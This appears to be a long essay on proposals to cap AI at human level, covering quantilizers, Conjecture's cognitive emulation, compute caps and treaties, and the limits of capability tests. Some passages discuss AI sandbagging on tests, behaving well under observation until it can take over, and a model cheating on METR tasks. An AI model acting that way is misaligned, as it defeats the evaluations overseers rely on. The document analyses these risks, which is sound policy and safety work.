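The risk also grows with repetition. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with each decision. The quantilizer's chance could be as high as one in 10,000. If it makes 10,000 independent decisions, or 10,000 copies make one each, the chance of at least one disaster could be about 63 per cent.

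A limit on expected harm is also different from a limit on capability. If a person solves a certain problem in one attempt out of a hundred, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might solve it every time. The same formula does keep very rare successes rare. If the person would succeed only once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer succeeds at most once in ten million. But this bound holds only if the quantilizer chooses a whole attempt at once, because its advantage can build up with every step if it chooses one step at a time.

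A chess quantilizer with q = 0.01 could use Maia to estimate how likely each move is and Stockfish to rank the moves. It would play Stockfish's top-ranked move whenever Maia gave that move a probability of at least 1 per cent. If 40 per cent of club players would find the top-ranked move in each position of a 40-move game, none of the quantilizer's moves would look unusual for a club player, but a club player's chance of finding all 40 would be about one in eight million billion.

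## Would restricting how a system reasons limit what it can do?

Developers who train a system on human examples restrict what it learns from. They could instead restrict how it reasons, so that it reaches its answers by steps that people would take and can follow. Leahy's company, Conjecture, proposed this in February 2023 under the name cognitive emulation. Conjecture hoped that a system that played chess well for the same reasons people do would also play only about as well as people.

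### How cognitive emulation is supposed to work

Conjecture calls computation "Magic" when it works well but nobody understands how. Most of a modern language model is Magic. Developers usually make models more capable by adding more of it, and find out afterwards what the new models can do. People were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release.

A cognitive emulation would instead consist of many small parts, most of which its builders understand. Suppose an insurer wants a system that assesses claims for lost luggage. A small language model extracts the date, the airline and the value of the luggage from the customer's letter. Ordinary code checks whether the policy was in force on that date. Another part compares the case with the policy's exclusions, as a clerk would, and passes doubtful cases to a person. Some of these parts contain Magic, but the builders know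 which ones and why they need them.

Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which rules out certain dangerous uses of memory unless the programmer marks a section of code as "unsafe". If a memory error occurs, the programmer knows to check those sections first.

Conjecture proposes to reproduce the logic of human thought without simulating neurons. Either code or a neural network could carry out that logic, as long as nothing unexpected happens in the background. An older idea is to scan a person's brain and run a copy of it on a computer. People might trust the copy because they trusted the person, but they would understand it no better than they understand a brain.

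There are two main reasons to expect such a system to stay within the human range, and the first comes from ordinary engineering. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) argues that engineers' understanding usually limits what they can build. If programmers keep adding features to software they don't understand, it eventually becomes too tangled to extend. Machine learning removed this limit, because developers can make a model more capable by adding data and computing power, without understanding it any better. Cognitive emulation would restore the limit. Builders could add an ability only after working out how people do the task, so they would know about the ability in advance and could stop at human level.

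The other reason is a test that Conjecture wants every such system to pass. Replacing the people in any arrangement with cognitive emulations should not break the arrangement or drastically change how it behaves. For example, an emulated clerk would be human-level in the way that matters to an office if it could replace a real clerk without anyone having to rewrite the office's rules. When the emulation fails, it should also fail in ways that people recognize from one another.

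Conjecture claims only that people know roughly where human thinking works and where it goes wrong, not that human minds are especially safe. It also accepts that a careless or malicious user could still do great harm. The main text describes designs that limit how intelligent and general a system can become, but a footnote corrects this to designs that allow the user to set that limit. This weakens the central claim, because the limit works only if the user chooses to apply it.

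### What Conjecture built

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described a plan to build libraries of human-level "macros", which are reusable routines for particular tasks, instead of one very intelligent model. Small models trained for specific purposes would support the macros. The company ruled out autonomous agents and swarms of agents, and wanted a person to stay involved. It also said it knew of no other AI architecture that both limited a system's capabilities and made the system reason in ways people can understand.

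This was an ambitious plan for a company that had 20 people in February 2024, according to Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*. That December, Leahy and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour set out a roadmap with five phases, and put cognitive emulation last:

| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Infrastructure | Make it easy to write and run programs that use language models | Tactics, an online platform that anyone could try |
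| 2. Programming language | Design a language especially for such programs | CTAC, an early proof of concept |
| 3. More tasks | Combine many parts and keep the whole manageable | Some debugging tools, not ready for release |
| 4. Harder tasks | Teach a model chosen pieces of knowledge and check what it learns from them | Internal research on adapting existing models |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that reason as people do | Some work, with no details published |

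The third phase was modeled on Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. Later programs can use earlier ones, so the system learns to do more while GPT-4 stays the same. People can read everything it has learned. But Leahy and Alfour point out that if a similar system could use a computer's keyboard and mouse, there would by default be no bound on what it might learn to do. They think people could control it by checking the programs and rejecting any that are too complex. Readable steps make these checks easier, but the limit comes from people rejecting programs.

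Readability can also get worse over time. Voyager began with sensible programs such as "craftChest" and later produced clumsy ones such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A library of thousands of such clumsy programs would be readable line by line but very hard to understand as a whole.

The fourth phase includes the idea of an "Empty Language Model", which would learn patterns of reasoning without any facts, after which its developers would add only the facts it needed. Conjecture could not afford to build one. This approach might limit capability more directly than anything else in the roadmap, because a model that had never learned any virology could not simply recall how to alter a virus. However, it would restrict what the model knows rather than how it reasons.

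On the fifth phase, Leahy and Alfour write that an account of what human cognition is and how to achieve it "will have to wait for another day". In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. The company had built tools for writing more orderly AI programs, but neither the original proposal nor the roadmap reports an experiment on whether human-like reasoning keeps a system at human level. The case for the limit therefore depends on arguments.

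### What would the restriction apply to?

A rule that a system must reason like a person could restrict the kinds of steps it takes, the number and speed of those steps, or the overall pattern of its thinking. Each restriction would affect its capability very differently.

#### Human-sized steps

Requiring each reasoning step to be one a person could take and understand would hardly limit what a system can do, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, one small step at a time.

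The steps can be larger than those of a computer program. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Conjecture mentions among the people with similar ideas, described a scheme in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of which can consult more copies. He intended it as a way to get much more out of a person's judgment than one person can provide, not as a limit.

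For example, the question might be which chess move to play. The person chooses the ten most promising moves and asks a different copy about each. Each copy chooses the ten most promising replies and asks ten more copies, and so on for six levels. At the bottom, a million copies each look at one position and judge who is winning. The answers pass back up, and at each level the copies report the best result for the side whose turn it is.

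The number of consultations is 10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ + 10⁶, or about 1.1 million. In each one, a person looks at a chess position and thinks about it in the ordinary way. But together they carry out a search like the ones Shannon described, and consider over a million positions, compared with 44 for de Groot's master. The whole system would very probably play much better than the person whose copies it uses.

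The amount of work grows quickly with the number of levels. The table assumes that everybody spends one hour thinking, asks all ten questions at once and waits for the answers, and that a working year has 2,000 hours:

| Levels below the first person | People and copies involved | Total work | Time until the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 111 | 111 hours | 3 hours |
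| 4 | 11,111 | 5.6 years | 5 hours |
| 6 | 1,111,111 | 556 years | 7 hours |
| 8 | 111,111,111 | 55,556 years | 9 hours |

The method is the same in every row. If "reasons like a human" describes each step, the system in the last row reasons like a human, just as the person working alone in the first row does.

The scheme might perform worse than these numbers. It needs questions that people can split into parts, and nobody knows how many important questions can be split. Even if only one consultation in a thousand goes wrong, a scheme with six levels will contain about 1,100 mistakes. Some will be harmless, such as misjudging a position that nobody would have chosen anyway, but one mistake can ruin a proof. These problems could make the scheme perform badly, but they wouldn't hold it to human level in particular.

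#### The number and speed of the steps

Developers could also allow only one copy of the system, working at human speed for no more than eight hours. These limits would reduce what any system could do, however it reasons, so the reduction would come from the restricted resources rather than the human-like method.

A limit on the number of steps also allows different levels of ability depending on the method. With a better method for the travelling-salesman problem, a computer can solve in under a second what would otherwise take years. If AlphaZero could look at only 44 positions per chess move, it would play worse than usual but perhaps still better than nearly everyone, because much of its strength comes from its network's judgment of a single position.

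Some of Conjecture's own rules restrict resources, including the ban on swarms and the requirement that a person stay involved. The second rule could be quite strict. A person who needs one minute to check each step can check 480 in an eight-hour day, and would need about nine years to check 1.1 million consultations. If a person must approve every step, the system can't do much more than people have time to approve, whether or not its steps resemble human thought.

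#### The whole pattern of human thought

The rule could instead require the system to think like a person in every respect, including what it notices, what it forgets and when it gives up. A single system like this, running at human speed, would stay at human level almost by definition, because it would have the weaknesses that keep people from doing better.

Nobody knows how to write down such a pattern. Conjecture itself says that much of human intuition counts as Magic. Builders could train a neural network to imitate the parts they can't explain, but the network would not necessarily share people's limits. For example, Centaur predicts people's choices in memory and planning experiments, but its memory is far better than theirs.

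Conjecture expects to leave out most human emotions, values and desires, which would make the system easier to direct towards different tasks. But people are held back partly by traits that we don't usually think of as part of intelligence. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and most mathematicians would not have had the patience. When people get stuck on a puzzle, they often guess and move on, while reasoning models keep working. A system that reasoned like an ordinary mathematician but never became bored or discouraged might solve problems that ordinary mathematicians abandon.

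To be sure that a system stays at human level, its builders would therefore have to know which human traits cause that limit. A commenter on the *Cognitive Emulation* proposal similarly objected that building systems as safe as humans, for the same reasons, requires knowing why humans are safe, which seems difficult.

#### Does understanding a system limit it?

Leahy and Alfour's argument about engineering seems more promising because it depends on what the builders understand rather than on how closely the system resembles a person. Builders who add only what they understand will probably progress more slowly, but their systems may still surpass human ability. Deep Blue's engineers designed its search and understood how it chose a move, but none of them could have beaten it. A calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, even though its designer understands it completely.

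Deep Blue's engineers did know that it would never do anything except play chess. Builders who understand a system can know which tasks it is unable to attempt, even if that understanding does not keep the system at human level on the tasks it was built for. The engineers could also have made Deep Blue's search shallower so that it played at about the level of a particular opponent. Conjecture's footnote about allowing the user to set a limit probably refers to this kind of adjustment.

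### Is human intuition too opaque to copy?

One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation*, a self-described OK chess player rated about 1400, said that AlphaZero seemed to play chess as he does. He calculates a few moves ahead, but no deeper than he did as a beginner. He finds good moves mostly through an intuition that he trained by solving puzzles and playing many games, and that he can't explain or pass on. He said human intelligence looked like "a load of opaque neural nets combined with a rudimentary search function".

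If he is right, Conjecture's chess slogan describes something quite close to AlphaZero, which is both opaque and superhuman. To avoid the opacity, people would have to replace a player's intuition with explicit rules, which Shannon considered a formidable job even for chess.

Conjecture can reply that it promised only to keep the Magic small and know where it is, not to remove all of it. A defender could also point to Allie, the chess program that learned from human games. Allie uses its network's predictions of human moves as its intuition, searches about as little as de Groot's master did, and plays at a very strong but still human level.

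Allie is perhaps the best example of a system that combines human-like intuition with human-like calculation and stays within the human range. However, its network is a black box, so nobody has explained the intuition. Its strength also depends on the size of the search, which its developers chose. They could train it only because websites have recorded an enormous number of human chess games, and there is no comparable record of how engineers decide which bridge designs to reject.

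### One employee or a thousand fast ones

Another commenter had heard from someone at Conjecture that the aim was a human-level system that would be safe to run at human speed. He objected that anyone who wants one human working at human speed can hire someone. A thousand copies, each running a thousand times as fast, would do a million person-years of work in a year. That would be more useful, but he considered it a completely different AI system, with new dangers that the proposal did not address.

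Employees are more valuable than the first half of the objection implies. As Leahy and Alfour note, the whole economy runs on human thinking, so a cheap and reliable source of it would be very valuable even if each copy was no better than a clerk. An emulated clerk would also have some advantages over a real one, because its builders could read and correct its steps and return it to an earlier state after a mistake.

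The second half is more serious because Conjecture hoped to use the systems to make much faster progress on aligning superintelligence, a problem that thousands of person-years of work might not solve. A single copy running at human speed would help little, and enough copies to make a difference might together exceed the human range.

A defender could answer that people have experience with large groups too. A university with ten thousand researchers is not a superintelligence in any sense that worries people, and as many emulations working at human speed under similar rules might not be either. This argument is fairly convincing as long as the speed stays human. Christiano's six-level scheme, however, delivers 556 years of work in seven hours, which is unlike anything a university has done.

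Speed could cause problems even without thousands of copies. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* asks whether a system is still human-level if it writes in seconds what takes a person hours and answers every email at once. It argues that societies depend on many human limitations that nobody has listed. For example, people in authoritarian countries need time to organise a protest, and the police can usually stop a small protest before it grows. If emulations could plan and coordinate much faster than people, such governments might become much less stable. That could be good in this case, but nobody designed these governments around the speed of communication, and nobody would have thought to include it in a list of limits.

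A more ordinary case is a council that asks residents to comment on a new road. The council assumes that a thoughtful letter takes an evening to write, so it takes a thousand letters as evidence that many people care. An emulation could reason exactly like a resident and still fail Conjecture's replacement test, because it could write all thousand letters overnight. Conjecture could require emulations to work slowly, but that would again restrict their speed rather than how they reason.

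*A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* concedes that any AGI would change society a great deal, and that emulations might do so more gently than the alternatives. This seems likely, since a fast system is presumably easier to live with if people understand its reasons.

### How far can human thought go?

A limit at the top of the human range is useful only if people know roughly where the top is. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* doubted that they do. People were bad at arithmetic until they invented a positional number system, in which a digit's value depends on its place, and then they became surprisingly good at it without any change in their brains. The commenter added that if we could look into Einstein's mind without knowing any classical mechanics, we would understand nothing, even though he had the same kind of brain as we do.

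This also weakens Leahy's claim that a cognitive emulation could invent only what John von Neumann could have invented. Von Neumann could have invented more if he had lived longer or had known mathematics that others discovered after his death. An emulation of him that worked for a thousand years might invent things he could not have invented in one lifetime.

*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* includes a related argument from one of its three authors. She regards both humans and advanced AIs as universal Turing machines, which can do any task in principle, so the only question is whether they can do it in a reasonable time and with few enough errors. Errors become rarer with practice, and she thinks it is about as hard to predict how quickly this will happen in an AI that people understand as in one they don't.

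Conjecture's defenders can argue, without knowing the exact upper limit, that people have always lived with one another's unknown potential, and that new methods usually spread slowly enough for others to learn them and adapt. Positional numerals took centuries to spread across Europe, so merchants and tax collectors had time to get used to them. But this argument works only for systems that discover and share new methods at a human pace. Fast copies of a system could all be using an equally important method within a day of finding it.

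A commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* suggested a law that an AGI may not do anything "you couldn't pay an employee to do". This is easy to understand and would rule out some frightening possibilities. But it would restrict what the system achieves without restricting how it reasons. It also doesn't specify which employee is the standard, or whether the employer may hire more than one.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

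In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge and human ways of thinking into their systems. This usually helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but in the long run it held the systems back, and simpler methods that could use more computing power overtook them. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks search and learning are the two general methods that benefit most from extra computing power.

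A commenter on the proposal applied similar reasoning to cognitive emulation. He thought it would be harder to build than an ordinary AGI because it resembled what researchers had tried before deep learning, which "didn't work at all" until they turned to Magic. Conjecture had more or less accepted this in advance. It called its approach a slower path to AGI and noted that AlphaZero was simpler and far stronger than Deep Blue, even though much more handcrafted work went into Deep Blue.

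If systems built from human knowledge tend to stop improving, that is a problem for somebody who wants the strongest possible system, but it might suit somebody who wants a limit. However, these systems don't stop at human level. Handcrafted chess programs went well past the best human players, while handcrafted translation programs remained far worse than human translators. A cognitive emulation would presumably also be better than humans at some tasks and worse at others.

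Its builders would then be tempted to replace the weakest parts with learned ones. If the part of the luggage system that compares cases with exclusions makes too many mistakes, the easiest remedy is to give that job to a large language model. The system gets better, but it contains more Magic, and its builders know less about what else it can do. Leahy and Alfour would still teach abilities to the model itself when a task has to be quick or depends on style, but only with a procedure that shows what the model has learned.

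Competition makes it more tempting for a company to use parts it doesn't understand. If one company uses only parts it understands and another uses whatever works best, customers will probably prefer the second company's product. Leahy and Alfour say their plan assumes people will choose not to go straight for superintelligence. It therefore depends on laws or agreements that restrain everyone else, and Leahy has since moved to an organisation that campaigns for such measures.

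### What human-like reasoning could still provide

Even if restricting how a system reasons does not set an upper limit on what it can do, it could make the system easier to predict and correct, and make it easier to hold someone responsible for the system.

Restricting how a system reasons helps with prediction mainly by showing what each part of the system is for. In the luggage example, the language model that reads letters may contain a lot of information about chemistry. But if it can pass on only a date, an airline and an amount of money, almost none of that information can affect what the system does. The builders can rely on this without understanding the model, because the limit is in the code around it. This works best for narrow jobs. A system that has to write free text or computer programs needs a much wider range of outputs, so more of the model's abilities can affect what the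 system does.

The prediction also depends on knowing how the system will change. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* uses the example of a child. Somebody who fully understood a two-year-old's brain would know what the child can do now, but not what the same brain will be able to do at 30. A cognitive emulation that keeps learning would raise the same difficulty. Leahy and Alfour propose adding knowledge one piece at a time, checking what else the model has learned as a result, and undoing the change if there are surprises. Such a check would be very useful, but they describe this research as highly speculative.

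One advantage of human-like mistakes is that people are already prepared for them. For example, bookkeepers know that people often swap two digits when copying a number. Swapping neighbouring digits always changes the number by a multiple of 9 (writing 71 instead of 17 adds 54), so if the accounts are out by a multiple of 9, an experienced bookkeeper looks for swapped digits first. A system that adds as Claude 3.5 Haiku does could be out by 10 instead, and this trick would not help find the mistake. Many other precautions, such as second signatures and cooling-off periods for large purchases, are similarly designed for mistakes that come from haste, tiredness or temptation.

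The most important benefit may be that people can inspect the system's reasoning. When Claude described how it had added two numbers, its account did not match what it had done. In a program built from readable parts, however, the computer carries out the same steps that people read. Leahy and Alfour say that people can review the program before it runs, watch and pause it while it runs, or go through the record afterwards. These checks do not reveal what happens inside any neural network that the program uses. As one commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* pointed out, dividing a system into parts does not automatically make it easier to understand, and its builders have to show that it does for each design.

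Leahy and Alfour also give a legal example. Suppose a programmer at Facebook added a line of code that made posts by members of an ethnic minority 10 per cent less popular. A court could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers who approved it. If a neural network learned to do the same thing from data, there would be no such line, and the company could blame the algorithm. A readable program would make it possible to hold someone responsible, even if the program chose posts far better than any human editor.

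## Can a human-level limit be set by hardware and confirmed by tests?

Hardware is an attractive place to set a limit because anyone with access to a computer can count its operations and measure its memory, even though nobody can yet write down how people think. One might expect a machine with no more computing power and memory than a brain to be no smarter than a person.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy's "artificial stupidity" proposal would limit an AGI's hardware to human capacity or less and add some human biases to its software.

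### Giving a machine the hardware of a brain

Trazzi and Yampolskiy collected estimates of human limits and suggested a restriction for each:

| | Estimate for a person | Restriction on the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per second | At most 10¹⁷ | No more than a person |
| Long-term storage | At most 10¹⁵ bits | About 10⁷ bits |
| Working memory | 7 items, give or take 2 | Two or three pointers to items in storage |
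| Time to process a complex image | Up to 0.1 seconds | An artificial delay |

Trazzi and Yampolskiy set the storage limit a hundred million times lower than their highest estimate for a brain, because a machine might store knowledge much more concisely than people do. They consider anything above 10¹⁰ bits unsafe, since the system could then keep its own copy of Wikipedia. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models tested on the 1,600 newer ConceptARC-style puzzles, has about 27 billion parameters, which take up about ten times the allowed storage even at four bits each. Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit that a general intelligence may be impossible to build under such heavy constraints.

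The human figures are also very uncertain. The 2020 version of Trazzi and Yampolskiy's paper gives 10¹⁷ operations a second as the most a brain performs, but also cites an estimate that a computer would need only 10¹⁴ to do everything a person does. A developer who used the higher figure might give a machine a thousand times as much computing power as it needed to match a person. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that many tasks lack standard data on human limits, and they ask researchers to collect it.

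People can't use all of their brain's computing power on whatever task they choose, a more basic problem that better data would not solve. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 small multiplications and roughly as many additions. A person with pencil and paper needs several minutes. A machine that performed only 1,000 such steps a second would finish in less than a second, although it would have about a hundred-trillionth of the brain's computing power on the higher estimate.

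Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognise this, writing that nothing guarantees that the brain's methods are the most efficient, and that an AI with restricted hardware could match a person in speed but be "still qualitatively superintelligent". They therefore assume that separate software limits would keep the quality of its thinking at human level. Limiting quality is harder than limiting speed, and the hardware limit does not help with it.

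Some of these software limits are human biases. The planning fallacy is the tendency to make overoptimistic plans, for instance by underestimating how long a project will take. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope this bias would prevent an AGI from successfully planning a takeover. Functional fixedness is the habit of using objects only for their usual purpose. Trazzi and Yampolskiy expect it to stop the system from hacking anything.

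They accept that some biases lead to irrational behaviour and that developers would have to add them cautiously. Biases would also probably not prevent much. The Sydney Opera House was completed, though ten years late, and people with all the usual biases have organised many successful coups. Other biases on the list help only if the system is already safe. Conservatism, for example, would make the system keep its initial values, including any bad ones.

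### Capping the computation used to train and run a model

In *Close the Gates* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a cap based on AI models instead of brains. He counts floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Under his proposal, nobody could use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a neural network, or run one at more than 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

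The training cap is about five times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4. Aguirre argues that GPT-4 and similar models already matched typical people on many tasks, and that training with more computation has reliably produced better models. He does not claim that the 10²⁶ cap marks the upper limit of human ability. He thinks nobody knows how much further AI can advance before people lose control of it, and that stopping will only get harder.

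Aguirre derives a running speed from similar figures. GPT-4 reportedly needed about 560 trillion operations to produce one token, and he estimates that seven tokens a second match the pace of human thought. At that pace, GPT-4 would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Under the cap of 10¹⁶, a similar model could produce about 18 tokens a second, or two and a half times the human pace.

The main advantage of such caps is that people can check them. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. In Aguirre's plan, chips in a large cluster would need regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep working, and the custodian would report how much computation the chips had done.

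However, these caps would not keep AI at human level on every task. Aguirre expects developers to spend perhaps half of a model's training budget on general abilities and the other half on a specialty, in which the model could be superhuman. He would also allow them to combine several models into a system that is both general and superhuman, as long as no single opaque part is both. The speed cap applies to each network, so it does not limit the number of copies.

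In *Keep the Future Human*, a later version of the proposal, the training cap is 10²⁷ FLOP and developers must register any training above 10²⁵. A model's total includes every computation that could have affected its output, such as preparing the data and training any other AI that produced some of it. Otherwise a developer could train a huge model, use it to generate training data for a small one, and declare only the computation spent on the small one.

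### Why a fixed cap allows more every year

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, developers get about 1.5 times as much computation for the same money, spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and need only about a third as much to achieve the same result because algorithms improve. A cap on training computation stops developers from taking advantage of cheaper hardware and higher spending, but they can still benefit from better algorithms.

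*Effective computation* is the amount of computation that today's methods would need to match the result of a better algorithm. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a fixed cap on computation allows 3⁵ = 243 times as much effective computation after five years.

Estimates of this rate vary widely. Genewein and colleagues cite 3 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3 to 60. The next table shows how five years at each rate would affect a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column uses Aguirre's figure for a top gaming graphics card, 330 trillion operations a second, and assumes the card has enough memory and runs at full speed.

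| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective computation under the fixed cap | Lower cap that would cancel the gain | Time to reach the lower cap on one gaming card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No change | 10²⁶ FLOP | 9,600 years |
| 3 times | 243 times as much | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 40 years |
| 6 times | 7,776 times as much | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 15 months |
| 60 times | 778 million times as much | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 6.5 minutes |

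Efficiency could hardly improve sixtyfold every year for five years, but even the lower rates would cause serious problems. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each time they would have to supervise smaller groups of chips as well. *The Closing Window* predicts that limits on computation will become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Aguirre also concedes that better algorithms may require a lower cap or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

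Estimates of the rate differ partly because it is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can look for models that match an earlier model's ability with less computation, or they can fix the amount of computation and record how much ability improves. Either way, a few unusual models can distort the result. If a new model matches one released a month earlier with a fifth of the computation, assuming the same gain every month gives a yearly rate of 5¹², or about 244 million.

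The second approach is more relevant to an upper limit, because regulators need to know how capable a model at the cap could be. Effective computation does not measure capability directly. A model with 243 times as much of it will not necessarily be 243 times as good at anything, and may be only slightly better at some tasks.

A developer can also make a model more capable without much further training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model had to answer in one attempt. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might show the same ability by reasoning for longer or trying many times. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training.

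Aguirre's cap on running speed addresses some of this, but it also allows more as models become more efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to run a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years the same cap would let a model as good as GPT-4 produce about 4,300 tokens a second, more than 600 times the human pace.

### Where laws and proposals draw the line

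Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI have drafted an international treaty to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Here is how this compares with Aguirre's two versions and the legal thresholds that Ansari lists:

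| Law or proposal | Training computation | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, in force | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes a systemic risk and adds duties |
| US executive order of 2023, no longer in force | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers had to report to the government |
| Aguirre, 2024 version | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Ban |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
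| Scher and colleagues | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

Every threshold in the table is an amount of computation, even where the rule is meant to stop AI from surpassing people. An inspector can count chips and check what they are doing, but cannot tell from this whether a model is smarter than a human. Ansari notes that neither the EU law nor the American order set a threshold for the computation used to run a model. The EU law also allows developers to exceed its threshold if they accept further obligations.

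The two sets of proposals have much the same purpose, yet the highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they prefer to err on the side of caution. Their limit would prevent anyone from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but people could still use existing models.

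Drift could erase much of this difference. After five years of threefold gains, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, which is more than Aguirre's original cap. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms. Such a restriction could slow the drift considerably, but it is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can have an idea without buying anything. They propose relying on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

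### What a failed test shows

A government could test every new model and ban any that did better than people, instead of counting computation. This limit would stay at the same level as algorithms improved. But it is much easier to show by testing that a system has an ability than that it lacks one.

Suppose a system solves a difficult problem that it has never seen, without help or a leaked answer. It clearly can solve that problem. If it fails, testers know only that it failed with the prompt, tools and time they gave it. A different prompt or another hour might have been enough. The best score that testers find is therefore a lower limit on what the system can achieve:

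best score found ≤ best score possible

Repeating a test gives stronger evidence of what a system cannot do, but only under the same conditions. If a system fails 300 independent attempts at a task, its testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its chance of success is below 1 per cent, because a system with a 1 per cent chance would fail all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But its chance could still be 1 in 10,000, in which case a million attempts would produce about 100 successes. The 300 failures also don't show how the system would perform with a better tool.

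Replacing the standard software around GPT-6 Astra raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. If a law had allowed only models scoring below 80 per cent, testers using the standard software would have approved Astra. Any customer could then have raised its score far above the limit by changing the software, without retraining the model.

The higher score is also a lower limit on the system's ability, although this test leaves almost no room for improvement. The AGI Society says there is no generally accepted test for AGI. A test that nobody has run on a system is even weaker evidence of a limit than a test the system has failed.

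All this assumes the system is trying to do well. Turing's machine made mistakes on purpose, and a system that can tell when it is being tested might do the same. Trazzi and Yampolskiy discuss Nick Bostrom's warning that an AI could behave well under observation until it no longer saw its supervisors as a threat. They suggest recording which processes run and how much computation each task takes, in logs the system cannot erase. Someone reading the logs might find that a system had done far more computation than its poor answer required, but would still have to work out what the computation was for.

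### Time horizons and cheating

The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The length of a task is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them much faster or slower.

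Time horizons are a natural choice for a human-level limit because they allow a direct comparison with people. A rule might, for example, prohibit models with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. But a horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a model with a 40-hour horizon will also complete some much longer tasks, especially if users can let it try repeatedly.

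The result can also depend heavily on scoring. METR's 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. A 40-hour limit would allow the model under one scoring method and ban it under the other two.

As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three.

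| Treatment of cheating | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 4 out of 10 | 40% |
| Leave it out | 4 out of 7 | 57% |
| Count it as success | 7 out of 10 | 70% |

By the first method, tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon because its success rate is below half, but by the other two they are within it. The three methods can give very different horizons if success falls only slowly as tasks get longer.

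Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether users can rely on a model's work. It makes less sense when testing whether the model's ability stays below an upper limit, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. Fooling a test can also take considerable skill, and that may be the kind of skill people want to limit.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Every test covers only some tasks, so one might hope for a definition that covers all of them. Legg and Hutter's measure, which earlier showed how much a score can depend on the choice of weights, attempts this. Its full formula in *Universal Intelligence* is:

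Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), added up over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| π | The agent, which chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, such as a game, which responds to actions with observations and rewards |
| E | All the environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward is never more than 1 |
| V(μ, π) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
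| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million. Choosing a reference machine to run the programs gives every agent a single score, so the formula can in principle rank any two agents. Deep Blue scores very low because it only plays chess. Legg and Hutter argue that a simple program that remembers which actions brought rewards would rank higher, since it would do slightly better in a huge number of environments.

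Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. Finding K requires ruling out every shorter program that might describe the environment. Some programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them in advance. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this halting problem as the reason the measure is incomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Researchers can estimate the scores by testing an agent on a sample of environments, but a better setup might have produced a higher score.

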